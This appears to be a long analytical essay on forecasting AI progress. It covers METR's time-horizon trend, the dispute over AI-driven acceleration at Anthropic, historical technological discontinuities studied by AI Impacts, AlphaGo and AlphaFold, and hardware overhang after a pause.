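The human times are the least certain part of METR's scale. The original analysis treats each task's time as exact, even if only a few people succeeded or an expert guessed. The pseudonymous forum writer ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data with that uncertainty included. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

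Both results can hold because an error that scales all the human completion times by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate. If three successive models have horizons of 1, 2 and 4 hours, but the human times should all be 2.3 times as long, the corrected horizons are 2.3, 4.6 and 9.2 hours, which still double at each step. A forecaster can therefore trust METR's doubling time more than a claim that a particular model has reached, say, an eight-hour horizon.

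An error that grows with task length would change the slope, and ErnestScribbler could not rule out such an error. For example, METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people. Suppose METR measured a rise from 1 to 16 hours, or four doublings, but the people who did the one-hour task would have needed 32 hours for the 16-hour task. The true rise would then be five doublings over the same period, and the true doubling time would be a fifth shorter than the measured one.

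### Did Anthropic speed up because of AI?

The acceleration of 2024 is fairly uncontroversial. The current dispute is about a second one, at Anthropic, that began in late 2025.

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Anthropic heavily redacted the published report, removing a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR notes that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

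The published part uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 have grown 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 until then, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the ratio to 1.4, either because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than others do.

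METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI that helps with research, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But it thinks factors other than AI probably played a larger part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

nostalgebraist, who found that OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's about a year later, offers a simpler explanation. If the first doubling came from large-scale reinforcement learning, the second may be the same thing arriving late. Nobody credited the 2024 doubling to AI research assistants, which were not good enough then. And if AI assistance were a new force on top of reinforcement learning, we might expect some company to have sped up twice by now, to about four times its original pace. nostalgebraist finds only one doubling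 at each company.

The two accounts disagree more about why the acceleration has lasted than about its start. OpenAI's record favours nostalgebraist's account, since its line stayed roughly straight at the higher slope after 2024, and no other cause is apparently needed to explain it. But the slope could have stayed steady even if its causes changed, with the early gains from reinforcement learning shrinking while help from AI grew to replace them.

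Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much AI must help researchers for METR's conclusion to hold. Progress comes from more training compute and better methods. If compute accounts for half of progress and grows no faster than before, methods must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate. If compute accounts for a third, methods must improve 2.5 times as fast. Improving methods takes researchers' work and experiments, and experiments also need compute. If work and experiments matter equally, the rate of improvement rises with the square root of the work, so tripling the rate takes nine times as much work.

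Cotra first estimates a factor of four to nine, then raises it to about ten because improvements get harder to find and a doubled pace uses up the easy ones sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report that AI helps them by a factor of about 12. This agreement gives METR only a little support, because the calculation assumes that AI caused the doubling, and people's impressions of their own productivity are a weak check on it.

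The break in the trend could be a one-time jump, a steeper slope, or both. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum writer dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with different trend lines. A jump at the arrival of Mythos, Anthropic's largest family of models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also fits the points well. The new trend is about 29 points a year, and the old one was about 15. If the extra 14 points were purely a jump, next year would bring 15 points again. If they reflect a new slope, it would bring 29. METR rejects a pure jump, but part of the difference could still be one. dprkay suspects that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached double only recently.

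In simulations, Ho and colleagues could detect a twofold acceleration within two or three months. At Anthropic, a full year of real scores still leaves the estimated acceleration between 1.1-fold and 2.9-fold, and the index can't show what caused it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that might, including the explanation, other than AI, favoured by one of its researchers whom METR quotes. Outsiders have good reason to believe that Anthropic sped up, but little basis for a figure as specific as 80%.

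Forecasts for 2027 depend heavily on what is causing the acceleration. If AI itself is speeding up progress, better models should speed it up further. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that a naive extrapolation leads to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, in under a year. But if Anthropic's doubling came from adopting large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did, it gives no reason to expect another doubling.

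### Why loss broke its trend and the indices did not

OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall about seven times faster in early 2026. Neither the ECI nor METR's own index, the MCI, shows a matching break in trend. In a December 5, 2026 research note, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich propose that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens. Techkoll reports that this is a hypothesis and that METR reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual research reports.

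A reasoning model's score on a hard benchmark depends partly on how well it uses the thousands of tokens of reasoning it writes, which loss does not measure. A model with a much lower loss can therefore score only slightly higher on an index than a rival that uses its reasoning better. This hypothesis is plausible, but it would explain a straight line only if, by coincidence, gains from longer reasoning slowed down at about the time when gains from pretraining sped up, and by a similar amount.

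The mismatch may also be smaller than it looks. If Ivanov's estimate for downloadable models is right, falling loss accounts for roughly half of their progress (between a quarter and two thirds, given the uncertainty). If the share were also half at OpenAI, and if the contribution of loss were proportional to its fall, a sevenfold acceleration in loss would make the index rise 0.5 + 0.5 × 7 = 4 times as fast, which would be obvious. But OpenAI's loss barely moved from 2022 to early 2026, while its models gained a great deal on the index, so the share due to loss was probably much lower. With a share of one tenth, the index would rise only 0.9 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6 times as fast, and that could easily go unnoticed in nine months of noisy scores.

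A third possibility is that the ECI tends to produce straight lines. dprkay suggests this because people design benchmarks in response to current models, and developers train models in response to benchmarks. If so, the ECI's straightness is partly a measurement artifact, and the index would be slow to reveal a real break in the trend. METR's horizon has a different weakness, since at the top of its range it relies on a few very long tasks.

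### Every exponential ends in an S-curve

A common objection to all such extrapolation is that nothing grows exponentially forever, so the curve must eventually flatten. For the time horizon the standard S-curve is

H = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where H is the horizon at time t, K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate, and t₀ is the turning point, at which the horizon reaches half the ceiling. Well before t₀ the curve is almost exactly K × e^(r(t − t₀)), which stays the same if we double K and move t₀ one doubling time later. Early data therefore can't distinguish a low ceiling that is near from a high one that is further away.

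If a horizon is now 12 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, a ceiling of 100 hours puts the turning point about ten months away. A ceiling of 10,000 hours, or roughly five years of full-time work, puts it almost three years away. Even with an enormous ceiling, then, the turning point would be fairly close at the present rate of growth, which supports the objectors. But someone who knows only that a ceiling exists can't choose between these dates or rule out later ones.

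The flattening would also be hard to see at first. On this curve, the horizon is 10% below the exponential when it reaches a tenth of its ceiling, and half the exponential at the turning point. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes around an estimate of 320, so a single measurement could be off by about a factor of two either way. A series of measurements would reveal the flattening earlier, because the doubling time gets longer as the horizon approaches the ceiling. At a quarter of the ceiling, doublings take a third longer than at the start. METR's doubling times have become shorter since 2019, so its record shows no sign of a ceiling.

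The objection becomes a forecast once somebody names what will run out. dprkay names several candidates. Reinforcement learning may already take such a large share of training compute that the share can't double again. AI companies' spending on tokens per researcher can't keep doubling either. At OpenAI it seems to have doubled in about five weeks in the summer of 2026, to $7,500 a day for a researcher at the 90th percentile of use. Even if the true cost to the company is a tenth of that, dprkay sees room for only a few more doublings, though cheaper ways of using tokens might delay the limit by some months. But Lorica reports that METR, which had seen Anthropic's internal data, found no obvious bottleneck to progress accelerating further over the next year.

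## How often has technology jumped ahead of its trend?

A trend can change slope, as AI's did in 2024, or it can jump, when one advance brings many years of progress at once. Researchers call such a jump a discontinuity. AI's record is too short to show how common discontinuities are, so AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, looked for them in older technologies, from bridges to explosives, in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020).

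### Turning a jump into years

The researchers began with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped, according to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. They asked colleagues and the public, searched online for abrupt-looking graphs, and, as Discover magazine reported, offered $50 to $500 for strong examples. For each case they looked for a metric with a usable history, such as the amount of cotton one person could clean in a day. They then calculated the size of the jump at each new data point:

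J = G/r − t

G is the gain since the previous data point, r is the earlier rate of progress per year, t is the number of years since that point, and J is the jump in years.

The George Washington Bridge in New York was about 130 years ahead of the trend in suspension bridge spans. Between 1826 and 1929, the record span grew from 176 to 564 metres, or about 3.8 metres a year (Korzekwa 2020, *Description vs simulated prediction*). The new bridge opened in 1931 with a span of 3,500 feet, or 1,067 metres (ASCE, *George Washington Bridge*). At the earlier rate, that 503-metre gain would have taken about 132 years instead of two.

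The size of the jump depends on the assumed shape of the trend. If the record had been growing by a constant percentage, it would have grown 1.1% a year. The same gain would then be worth about 56 years of growth, and the jump would shrink to 54 years. AI Impacts treats a trend as a straight line unless it curves upwards, and tends to assume an exponential when the shape is unclear.

### What turned up in 38 trends

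AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas. It counted every jump of more than ten years, then judged which were "robust", meaning the new point lay clearly outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend.

| | All | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Jumps of 10 to 100 years | 49 | 6 |
| Jumps of more than 100 years | 39 | 14 |
| Trends with a jump of more than 100 years | 15 | 12 |

Only ten events produced the 14 large robust jumps, because one event can cause jumps in several metrics. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists the events, which range from an Egyptian pyramid of about 2650 BC to a superconductor of 1987.

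Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives had gone from half to twice the power of TNT by weight. The bombs of 1945 were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, which AI Impacts counts as a jump of about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Grace points to several likely causes. Nuclear fission was a newly discovered source of energy, far more concentrated than chemical energy. A chain reaction needs a minimum mass of material, so a much smaller bomb wouldn't have worked. The United States also spent about $23 billion in 2018 money on the project, and by the time scientists understood that such a bomb was possible, it was already worth a huge effort. Nuclear weapons weren't clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same effect, so there was no clear jump in cost-effectiveness.

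The jump in 1919, when an aircraft first crossed the Atlantic non-stop, had a different cause. The aircraft crossed about four times as fast as the best passenger liner, which was equivalent to roughly 350 years of progress at the earlier rate in the speed of carrying a military payload across the ocean. The jump occurred because aircraft could now fly the necessary 1,600 miles, not because they had suddenly become faster. They had been improving for sixteen years, but none of that progress counted towards the Atlantic record until they had the range to cross.

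A forecaster could have predicted a jump of this kind, as Grace points out about the first intercontinental missile in 1957. A missile that coasts for most of its flight has to be extremely fast to reach another continent, so anyone following rocket speeds as well as Atlantic crossing speeds could have foreseen that the crossing record would leap once rockets had the range.

### Computing before AlphaGo

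Grace had already studied progress in software before this project. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, covered logic problems, board games, the factoring of large numbers, physics simulations, industrial optimization and machine learning. Progress was mostly incremental and fairly smooth on a scale of years. Chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year for four decades, and Go programs about one handicap stone a year for three. The record for the largest number factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year. (Elo is a rating scale on which a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. A handicap stone is a free move given to the weaker player in Go.)

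Better software contributed 50% to 100% as much as better hardware. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) explains that, for the two games, Grace estimated how much strength a doubling of hardware adds and credited the rest of the improvement to software.

Programs for logic problems improved by 5% to 15% a year overall, but the rate varied widely between particular problems. Grace warns that people report on fast-moving problems more often than on slow ones, so the sample probably overstates the pace of progress.

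Later work on chess supports this. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump of more than ten years between 1984 and 2018. The most notable jump, in 2008, put chess AI four years ahead of its trend. Image recognition, the other AI trend in the collection, had no ten-year jump either, even when AlexNet, a neural network, won the field's main contest in 2012.

### AlphaGo

In October 2015, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European Go champion Fan Hui by five games to none, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Many people thought this had happened about ten years early. Brundage (2016) disputes that in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, written just before the match with Lee.

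AlphaGo's jump looks smallest when measured in handicap stones. *Learning to Play* (2026) puts the early AlphaGo at the level of a 5-dan professional. On the scale in computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, this equals 7⅔ amateur dan, and each amateur dan is worth one stone. Facebook's program was rated a solid 5 dan at about that time. AlphaGo was therefore less than three stones ahead, or less than three years at the old rate of one stone a year. Lee Sedol's rank corresponds to 9 amateur dan, so the version that beat him was at least four years ahead. These figures are rough, because Go servers and national associations rate players differently.

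The jump looks larger in Elo points than in handicap stones. The smallest version of AlphaGo, at around 2,200 points, was only slightly stronger than the best earlier programs, and the largest was well above 3,000. A gain of 800 points would take 16 years at the pace of chess programs, which is 50 points a year, but 8 years if Go programs had been gaining 100 points a year. The two measures can differ because a stone may be worth more Elo points among strong players than among weak ones.

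Adjusting for hardware removes much of the jump. The smallest version of AlphaGo ran on 48 ordinary processors and one graphics processor, and the largest on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors. Brundage could find no other program that used more than about 36 ordinary processors, although Facebook's used 64 graphics processors. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 246 Elo points in Go, so a hundredfold increase would bring nearly 500. Brundage concludes that AlphaGo probably played better than earlier programs would have on equal hardware, but by much less than the unadjusted gap.

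The adjustment helps measure how much the methods had improved, but forecasting when a machine would beat the world champion required the unadjusted rating. Even by that rating, the surprise was modest for anyone who had used the long trend. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated it and expected superhuman Go in four years, which was one year too early. Brundage adds that progress slowed after Yamashita's forecast, so one made in early 2015 would probably have given a later date.

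The pace of progress in computer Go also changed with AlphaGo. *Learning to Play* attributes only about 200 rating points to the use of a cluster of machines, and later versions depended less on hardware. According to *Between Progress and Potential Impact of AI* (2018), AlphaGo Zero, published in October 2017, played better than the version that beat Fan Hui and needed less compute. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that AlphaGo Zero's rating was about 4,500 after three days of training, compared with 3,739 for the version that beat Lee Sedol.

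### AlphaFold 2

AlphaFold 2, also by DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional structure of a protein from its chemical sequence. Every two years the CASP contest tests such programs on structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published, and scores them from 0 to 100. On the hardest proteins, the best team's median score was about 40 in 2016. The first AlphaFold reached 59 in 2018, when the runner-up scored about 52, and AlphaFold 2 reached 87 in 2020.

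Whether this was a jump depends mostly on which earlier trend we extend. From 2016 to 2018 the best score rose by 9.5 points a year. At that rate the next 28 points would have taken about three years. They took two, so the jump was one year. But over the longer period before 2018, scores had risen much more slowly. If that older trend was half a point a year, the same 28 points would have taken 56 years. AI Impacts' rules favour the longer trend, because under them a new, faster trend counts only after two jumps in a row.

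Changing the metric has a smaller effect. The error, measured as the distance from a perfect score, fell from 60 to 41 and then to 13. Extending the first fall at a constant percentage rate puts AlphaFold 2 about four years ahead of trend instead of one.

Adjusting for hardware makes this jump more impressive, whereas it made AlphaGo's less impressive. Thompson and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of 6.7 points in protein folding. At that rate, a 28-point gain would require about 15,000 times as much computing power. Such an increase is implausible over two years, so most of the gain must have come from better methods.

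### What the collection can't show

The most serious problem with AI Impacts' figures is selection bias. The researchers looked for jumps, paid for examples of them, and preferred metrics that seemed likely to contain one. The finding that 32% of trends had a large robust jump is therefore not a base rate for technology in general. AI Impacts concedes this and calls its figures a loose upper bound, but it also notes that it studied some trends for only short periods and may have missed jumps outside them.

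In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere took a less selective sample of 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list that was not compiled with jumps in mind. Sempere judged that 12 of them (24%) had a big jump and guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which leaves about 8%. The guess has some support, since AI Impacts had found three large robust jumps among eight technologies that both studies covered. But Sempere judged most cases by reading an encyclopedia entry, and suspects that an interest in jumps led to some false positives.

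Sparse data can also create apparent jumps. When there is only one data point every fifty or a hundred years, as in the record of book production, ordinary noise can put a point a century ahead of its trend. Two obscure eighteenth-century cotton gins appear to be more than a thousand years ahead of their trend, perhaps because records of earlier machines are missing. AI Impacts addresses this problem with its robust category, which excludes 68 of the 88 jumps. But the category relies on a researcher's judgement, and Sempere thinks it is too strict because it excludes the fall in book prices after the printing press. Grace expects further corrections to change the list of ten events by no more than three.

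The size of a jump can depend as much on the curve assumed for the trend as on the data. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbola that fits the data on earlier warships better.

Some of the jumps that survive these checks had little practical importance. The *Great Eastern* lost money for years. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for any message of more than about 1,400 words, and the cable failed within weeks. Penicillin, however, changed medicine without a jump in any of the syphilis statistics that AI Impacts checked. Grace accepts that importance and discontinuity are only loosely connected, and the data support this. Metrics for a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, had 4.6 jumps per trend,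 compared with 0.7 for all other metrics. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* therefore claims only that jumps of more than about ten years are rare on natural metrics that people want to improve.

### A prior for forecasters

AI Impacts found an average of 0.001 large robust jumps per trend per year, which is close to Sempere's estimate of about 0.1% a year. The agreement is partly luck, because the selection of trends pushes AI Impacts' figure up while long, slow centuries in some of those trends push it down. Sempere gets about 1% a year for technologies that jump at some point, counting only from 1750 or the start of the technology, whichever came later. For a broad measure of AI ability, 0.1% a year is a reasonable starting point for the chance of a jump equal to a century or more of progress at the previous rate, and 1% is a generous upper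 limit. The chance should be several times higher for a narrow feature that few people are trying to improve.

AI Impacts also reports that 1.4% of new data points were large robust jumps, but this figure doesn't transfer to AI. For an AI index that gets 20 new records a year, the figure would imply a 25% chance each year of a jump equal to a century of progress on the previous trend.

In a field that moves this fast, even a ten-year jump would be extreme. METR's time horizon doubled about every 196 days over the long run, so ten years of progress would multiply it by about 400,000. A model that could do one-hour tasks would be followed directly by one that could do tasks of 200 working years. The step that came with reasoning models was far smaller. A sudden surge of money would not easily produce a ten-year jump either. According to a comment on Sempere's post, a ten-thousandfold increase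 in spending on one AI project would have been slightly less than four years ahead of the trend at the time. At the more recent rate, with compute growing 4.1-fold a year, it would be about six and a half years ahead.

AI Impacts did not count smaller jumps, which are the ones worth planning for. Chess had one notable jump in 34 years, equal to about four years of progress, and Go had one in about three decades, equal to perhaps three to eight years of progress. That suggests any one well-measured task has roughly a 3% chance per year of a jump of several years. Two games are a small sample, and people study Go partly because of AlphaGo, so the true figure could easily be 1% or 10%.

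A forecaster who sees a jump should also expect faster progress after it. Fifteen of AI Impacts' 38 trends changed speed sharply at some point, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking, but AlphaGo Zero's rapid gains fit the pattern.

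## Do jumps follow a build-up of unused hardware?

Chess and Go each had about one notable jump in three decades, but forecasters can't use that base rate to predict when the next one will come. If the rule about unused hardware were right, they could predict this, because they would see the surplus before the jump. People call such a surplus a hardware overhang, but they use the term for three different claims, and evidence about one is often barely relevant to the others.

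### Copies, pauses and new methods

AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines a hardware overhang as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when somebody develops the software. Many copies of the first such system would then soon be running. If the software arrived while hardware was still expensive, powerful AI would stay rare for a time.

Recent arguments about slowing AI down mostly concern a pause. If governments banned all progress in AI for five years while chips kept improving, developers could train much larger models as soon as the ban ended, and AI might jump back towards its old trend. Zach Stein-Perlman, in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, describes two simple models of what would happen. In one, developers return to the curve they would have been on without the pause. In the other, progress resumes at the old rate, so AI stays five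 years behind permanently. Stein-Perlman expects the outcome to fall somewhere between the two.

The remaining claim is that a jump can happen without a pause if suitable chips are already on sale, known methods use them badly, and a new method then makes them valuable.

| Claim | What builds up | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | Hardware that could run an AI nobody has built yet | Very many copies, soon after the first |
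| Pause | Better and cheaper chips while AI work stands still | Fast growth when work resumes, back towards the old trend |
| New method | Hardware that known methods use badly | A jump in ability soon after the discovery |

Only the pause and new-method claims are about how capable the best model is. The copies claim is about how many systems exist, so benchmark scores can't test it.

### How many copies could run?

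The copies claim follows almost automatically from present training methods. By the corrected scaling formula, the best use of 10²⁶ operations is to train a model with about a trillion parameters on 16 trillion tokens of text. If training takes 100 days, the computers process about 1.9 million tokens a second. Running a model takes about a third as much compute per token as training it, so the same computers could afterwards produce about 5.6 million tokens a second. That is enough to run roughly 110,000 copies at 50 tokens a second each. The real number would be lower because chips work less efficiently when they generate text, but even a tenth of that estimate would be 11,000 copies.

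That hardware may not be idle, however. Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). The same kind of chip suits AI, and factories could easily switch to new designs. By mid-2026 the surplus had become a shortage. AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months, but demand was growing faster, and rents for four-year-old chips had begun to rise after a long decline. A developer with a new model can still run thousands of copies, but it has to take the chips from customers or other research.

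### Heninger's search for a leap after a pause

Jeffrey Heninger looked for past cases of the pause claim in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (AI Impacts, 2023). Heninger checked several hundred graphs from the 135 entries of the Performance Curve Database, most of which record a technology's average cost and output over time, and the 21 case studies from AI Impacts' investigation of jumps. Each case had to show a clear trend, followed by an interruption and then faster growth back to the trend. The interruption had to have an outside cause, such as war or regulation, and the later growth had to come from improvements in an input to the technology, such as engines for cars or chips for AI.

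Heninger found no good example. The nearest was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work, and did not properly resume until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft, though private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car took the record for the first time, and for two years the record rose extremely fast. It did not quite catch up with the old trend before progress stopped again.

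This case fits the new-method claim about as well as it fits the pause claim, since the burst came from a new kind of engine that another industry had paid for. Very few people were trying to break the record, and Heninger suspects that if it had mattered more, someone would have built a jet car earlier and progress would have been smoother.

The graph of optical cables looked most like a leap after a pause, but the pause had a technical cause. Earlier generations of cable had usually needed one important change each, while the fourth needed three at once, so it came late and brought a larger gain. Progress in particle accelerators also alternated between slow and fast periods as one design reached its limits and another replaced it.

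Alcohol is a rare case of a ban that a government later reversed. During Prohibition in the United States, from 1920 to 1933, American industrial methods improved and other countries kept producing alcohol, so costs might have dropped sharply when the ban ended. Heninger could not find usable price data, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest a sudden fall in cost.

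Heninger offers three explanations, all of them tentative:

- Bans seldom end completely. American scientists stopped all experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and replaced the ban with strict guidelines a year later. The rules are still tighter than they were before the ban.
- A ban drives away money and people. Investors might return quickly, but students who chose another career would not.
- A ban also slows the input. AI is a major market for graphics chips, so chipmakers would have less reason to improve them during a pause. Jet engines did not depend on racing cars for their sales.

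Nuclear power illustrates how modest people's expectations usually are. Its advocates hope that lighter regulation would cut construction costs tenfold, back to their 1960s level, rather than the roughly millionfold that extrapolating the 1960s trend would imply.

Heninger reports that many graphs showed interruptions followed by similar or slower growth, but doesn't say how many of those interruptions came from outside and later ended completely. If there were only five, and none led to a full recovery, the true rate of full recovery could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. The first explanation is also about whether a ban would ever end cleanly, and leaves open what would follow if it did. Heninger concludes, fairly cautiously, that a leap after an AI pause is plausible enough to worry about but shouldn't be the default forecast.

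### If compute is what limits AI

A reader of the AI Impacts blog raised the main objection. In most technologies, progress depends on research into the technology itself, and a pause stops that research. In AI, the bottleneck may be compute, which would keep getting cheaper even if frontier developers paused.

In the discussion of *Against argument from overhang risk*, one participant calls the recent chip shortage very strong evidence that a pause would not lead to a sudden jump all the way to superintelligence. Another thinks a shortage makes a spike more likely. In that participant's example, Nvidia releases three new generations of graphics cards during a three-year pause, each four times as good as the last, so a billion dollars buys 64 times as much compute when the pause ends.

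The two are partly about different things. A shortage means that there is no large stock of idle hardware for a new method to use. It also means that developers would use more compute if they could get it, which is when cheaper chips would matter after a pause.

The 64-fold figure is a high estimate, because it assumes a new generation every year and takes its factor of four from a comparison of how fast two cards run models. If chips improved only at the pace of Moore's law, doubling every two years, they would improve 2.8-fold in three years. Without a pause, training compute growing 4.1-fold a year would have risen 69-fold over the same period. A developer with an unchanged budget would therefore recover almost all the lost growth if chips improved 64-fold, but only about nine months of it if they improved 2.8-fold. To recover the rest with the smaller improvement, it would have to spend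 about 24 times as much.

The size of the jump after a pause depends heavily on how much investment continues during it. If investors lost interest, as Heninger expects, AI would not recover most of the lost growth for some time. If everyone knew when the pause would end, companies could keep building data centres until then. Even a full recovery would only return AI to its previous trend.

Training methods matter as well as hardware. Stein-Perlman asks how much weaker GPT-4 would have been if someone had trained a model of that size in 2018. If the answer is "not much", developers could catch up after a pause just by buying chips. Ho and colleagues estimate that the necessary compute halves every 8 months, which implies a 180-fold reduction in five years. Patel and Han's experiment implies a halving every 13 months, or about a 24-fold reduction. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less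 training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, OpenAI historically used about 100 times more compute for each whole-numbered GPT. The 2018 model would therefore have been very roughly one GPT generation weaker. A pause that stopped research as well as training would leave a similar gap, which better chips alone would not close at once.

### A chess champion on a 1994 desktop

Chess offers a way to measure how much old hardware could have done with better software. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was a supercomputer with 30 processors and 480 specialized chess chips. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), the pseudonymous forum writer hippke calculated that the modern program Stockfish 8 needs only 68 million instructions a second to play at Kasparov's level of 2,850 Elo points. That is slightly less than the 70 million a 486 desktop processor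 from 1994 can run.

hippke did not run Stockfish on an old machine. The experiment consisted of 10,000 simulated matches in which hippke limited how many positions the program could search, then used old benchmark results to convert each limit into a processor speed. hippke puts the error in compute at about 20%, and certainly below 50%, and the dates could be off by up to two years. The simulated machines also had modern amounts of memory, which a real 1994 desktop did not.

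The gap between Stockfish and the older programs peaked at the equivalent of a little more than ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute. It was smaller on the slowest machines, where no program can do much. Neural networks did less well on old hardware. Leela Chess Zero, which is built around one, needed about twice Stockfish's compute to reach 3,000 points, and some old computers didn't have enough memory to hold its network.

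Desktop computers in 1994 were therefore already fast enough to run a world-class chess program, but the software didn't exist yet. No ten-year jump followed, because programmers discovered the improvements one at a time and each used only a little of the surplus hardware. The surplus limits how far a single discovery could advance the record, but it is no reason to expect one discovery to produce the whole gain.

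It also isn't clear that anyone could have written Stockfish in 1994. Its developers could test their ideas on computers more than a thousand times as fast as a 486, so developing a program may take far more hardware than running it.

### AlexNet and the decade after it

AlexNet, the winner of the 2012 image-recognition contest, is the best-known case of a new method that used existing hardware. Its developers trained it on two gaming graphics cards of a model sold since 2010. Nvidia had offered tools for general calculation on its graphics chips since 2007, and the basic design of the network went back to the 1980s. But AlexNet also relied on recent data, a large collection of labelled photographs that dated only from 2009.

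The best error rate in the contest was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. AlexNet reduced it to 16.4% in 2012. At the earlier pace, that improvement would have taken about four years instead of one, so AlexNet was about three years ahead of the trend. Two data points are too few to establish a reliable trend, but the estimate is consistent with AI Impacts' finding that this was not a ten-year jump.

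AlexNet didn't get all it could from its hardware either. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, cites an estimate that the compute needed to match AlexNet's performance fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. As in chess, researchers found these savings over several years.

AlexNet's success also led developers to use far more hardware. At 4.1-fold a year, training compute grows about 1.3-million-fold in a decade, while Moore's law gives a factor of 32. The remaining factor of roughly 40,000 had to come from buying more chips, designing chips for AI and training for longer. The world could evidently supply far more computing power than AI had been using. But developers needed money, engineering and confidence to use it, and they scaled up by a fairly steady factor each year. Someone who noticed the surplus in 2012 would have been right to forecast a decade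 of fast growth rather than one great leap.

Reinforcement learning followed the same pattern on a smaller scale. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) guessed that the reinforcement learning behind o3 had used about as much compute as GPT-4's pretraining. AI companies already owned enough hardware for about 30 times more, but they didn't have enough useful practice tasks. The essay expected them to fix that fairly soon.

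Some of the gain from reasoning models came as a sudden jump. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to them was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, or about 20 months of growth at the usual rate. The rest came gradually, through faster growth in Epoch AI's index since 2024. AlphaGo, which ran on far more hardware than its rivals, was perhaps three to eight years ahead. The record in AI therefore supports a weak form of the new-method claim, in which surplus hardware allows a jump of a few years followed by a period of faster progress. The record contains no jump of ten years or more from this cause.

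### Did OpenAI use up a surplus in 2026?

The most recent possible example is the steep fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss since February 2026. If gw is right that the fall reflects delayed research and a compute overhang, OpenAI had something like a two-year pause in scaling up pretraining.

Epoch AI had predicted part of this before GPT-6 existed. It observed that GPT-5 had broken OpenAI's habit of scaling up each generation, which left the company with more compute relative to the size of its training runs. It expected that growth in training compute could return strongly.

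Stored-up compute could have been enough to produce the fall in loss from about 0.90 to 0.78 if the floor for OpenAI's code, which is unknown, is about 0.66 or lower. This assumes that OpenAI's available compute grew 4.1-fold a year through the two flat years and the nine months after them, for a total increase of 48-fold. But OpenAI did train a larger model, GPT-4.5, in early 2025. If the calculation starts from that model's release date and its loss of 0.876, the floor would have to be about 0.61 or lower for stored-up compute to be enough.

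Pachocki expects new capabilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70, so OpenAI must believe the floor is below 0.68. Extra compute alone could therefore explain the break, though this doesn't show that it did. Part of the research hardware was presumably running experiments and reinforcement learning during the flat years, and OpenAI would have had to move it to pretraining.

### Methods that pay off only at large scale

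*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives evidence that the benefit of a new method can depend on the hardware available. It measures a new method by its compute-equivalent gain, f(C), where the new method needs compute C/f(C) to match the old method's performance with compute C. This gain is the same on any compute budget if f is constant, but it grows with C if the method is scale-dependent.

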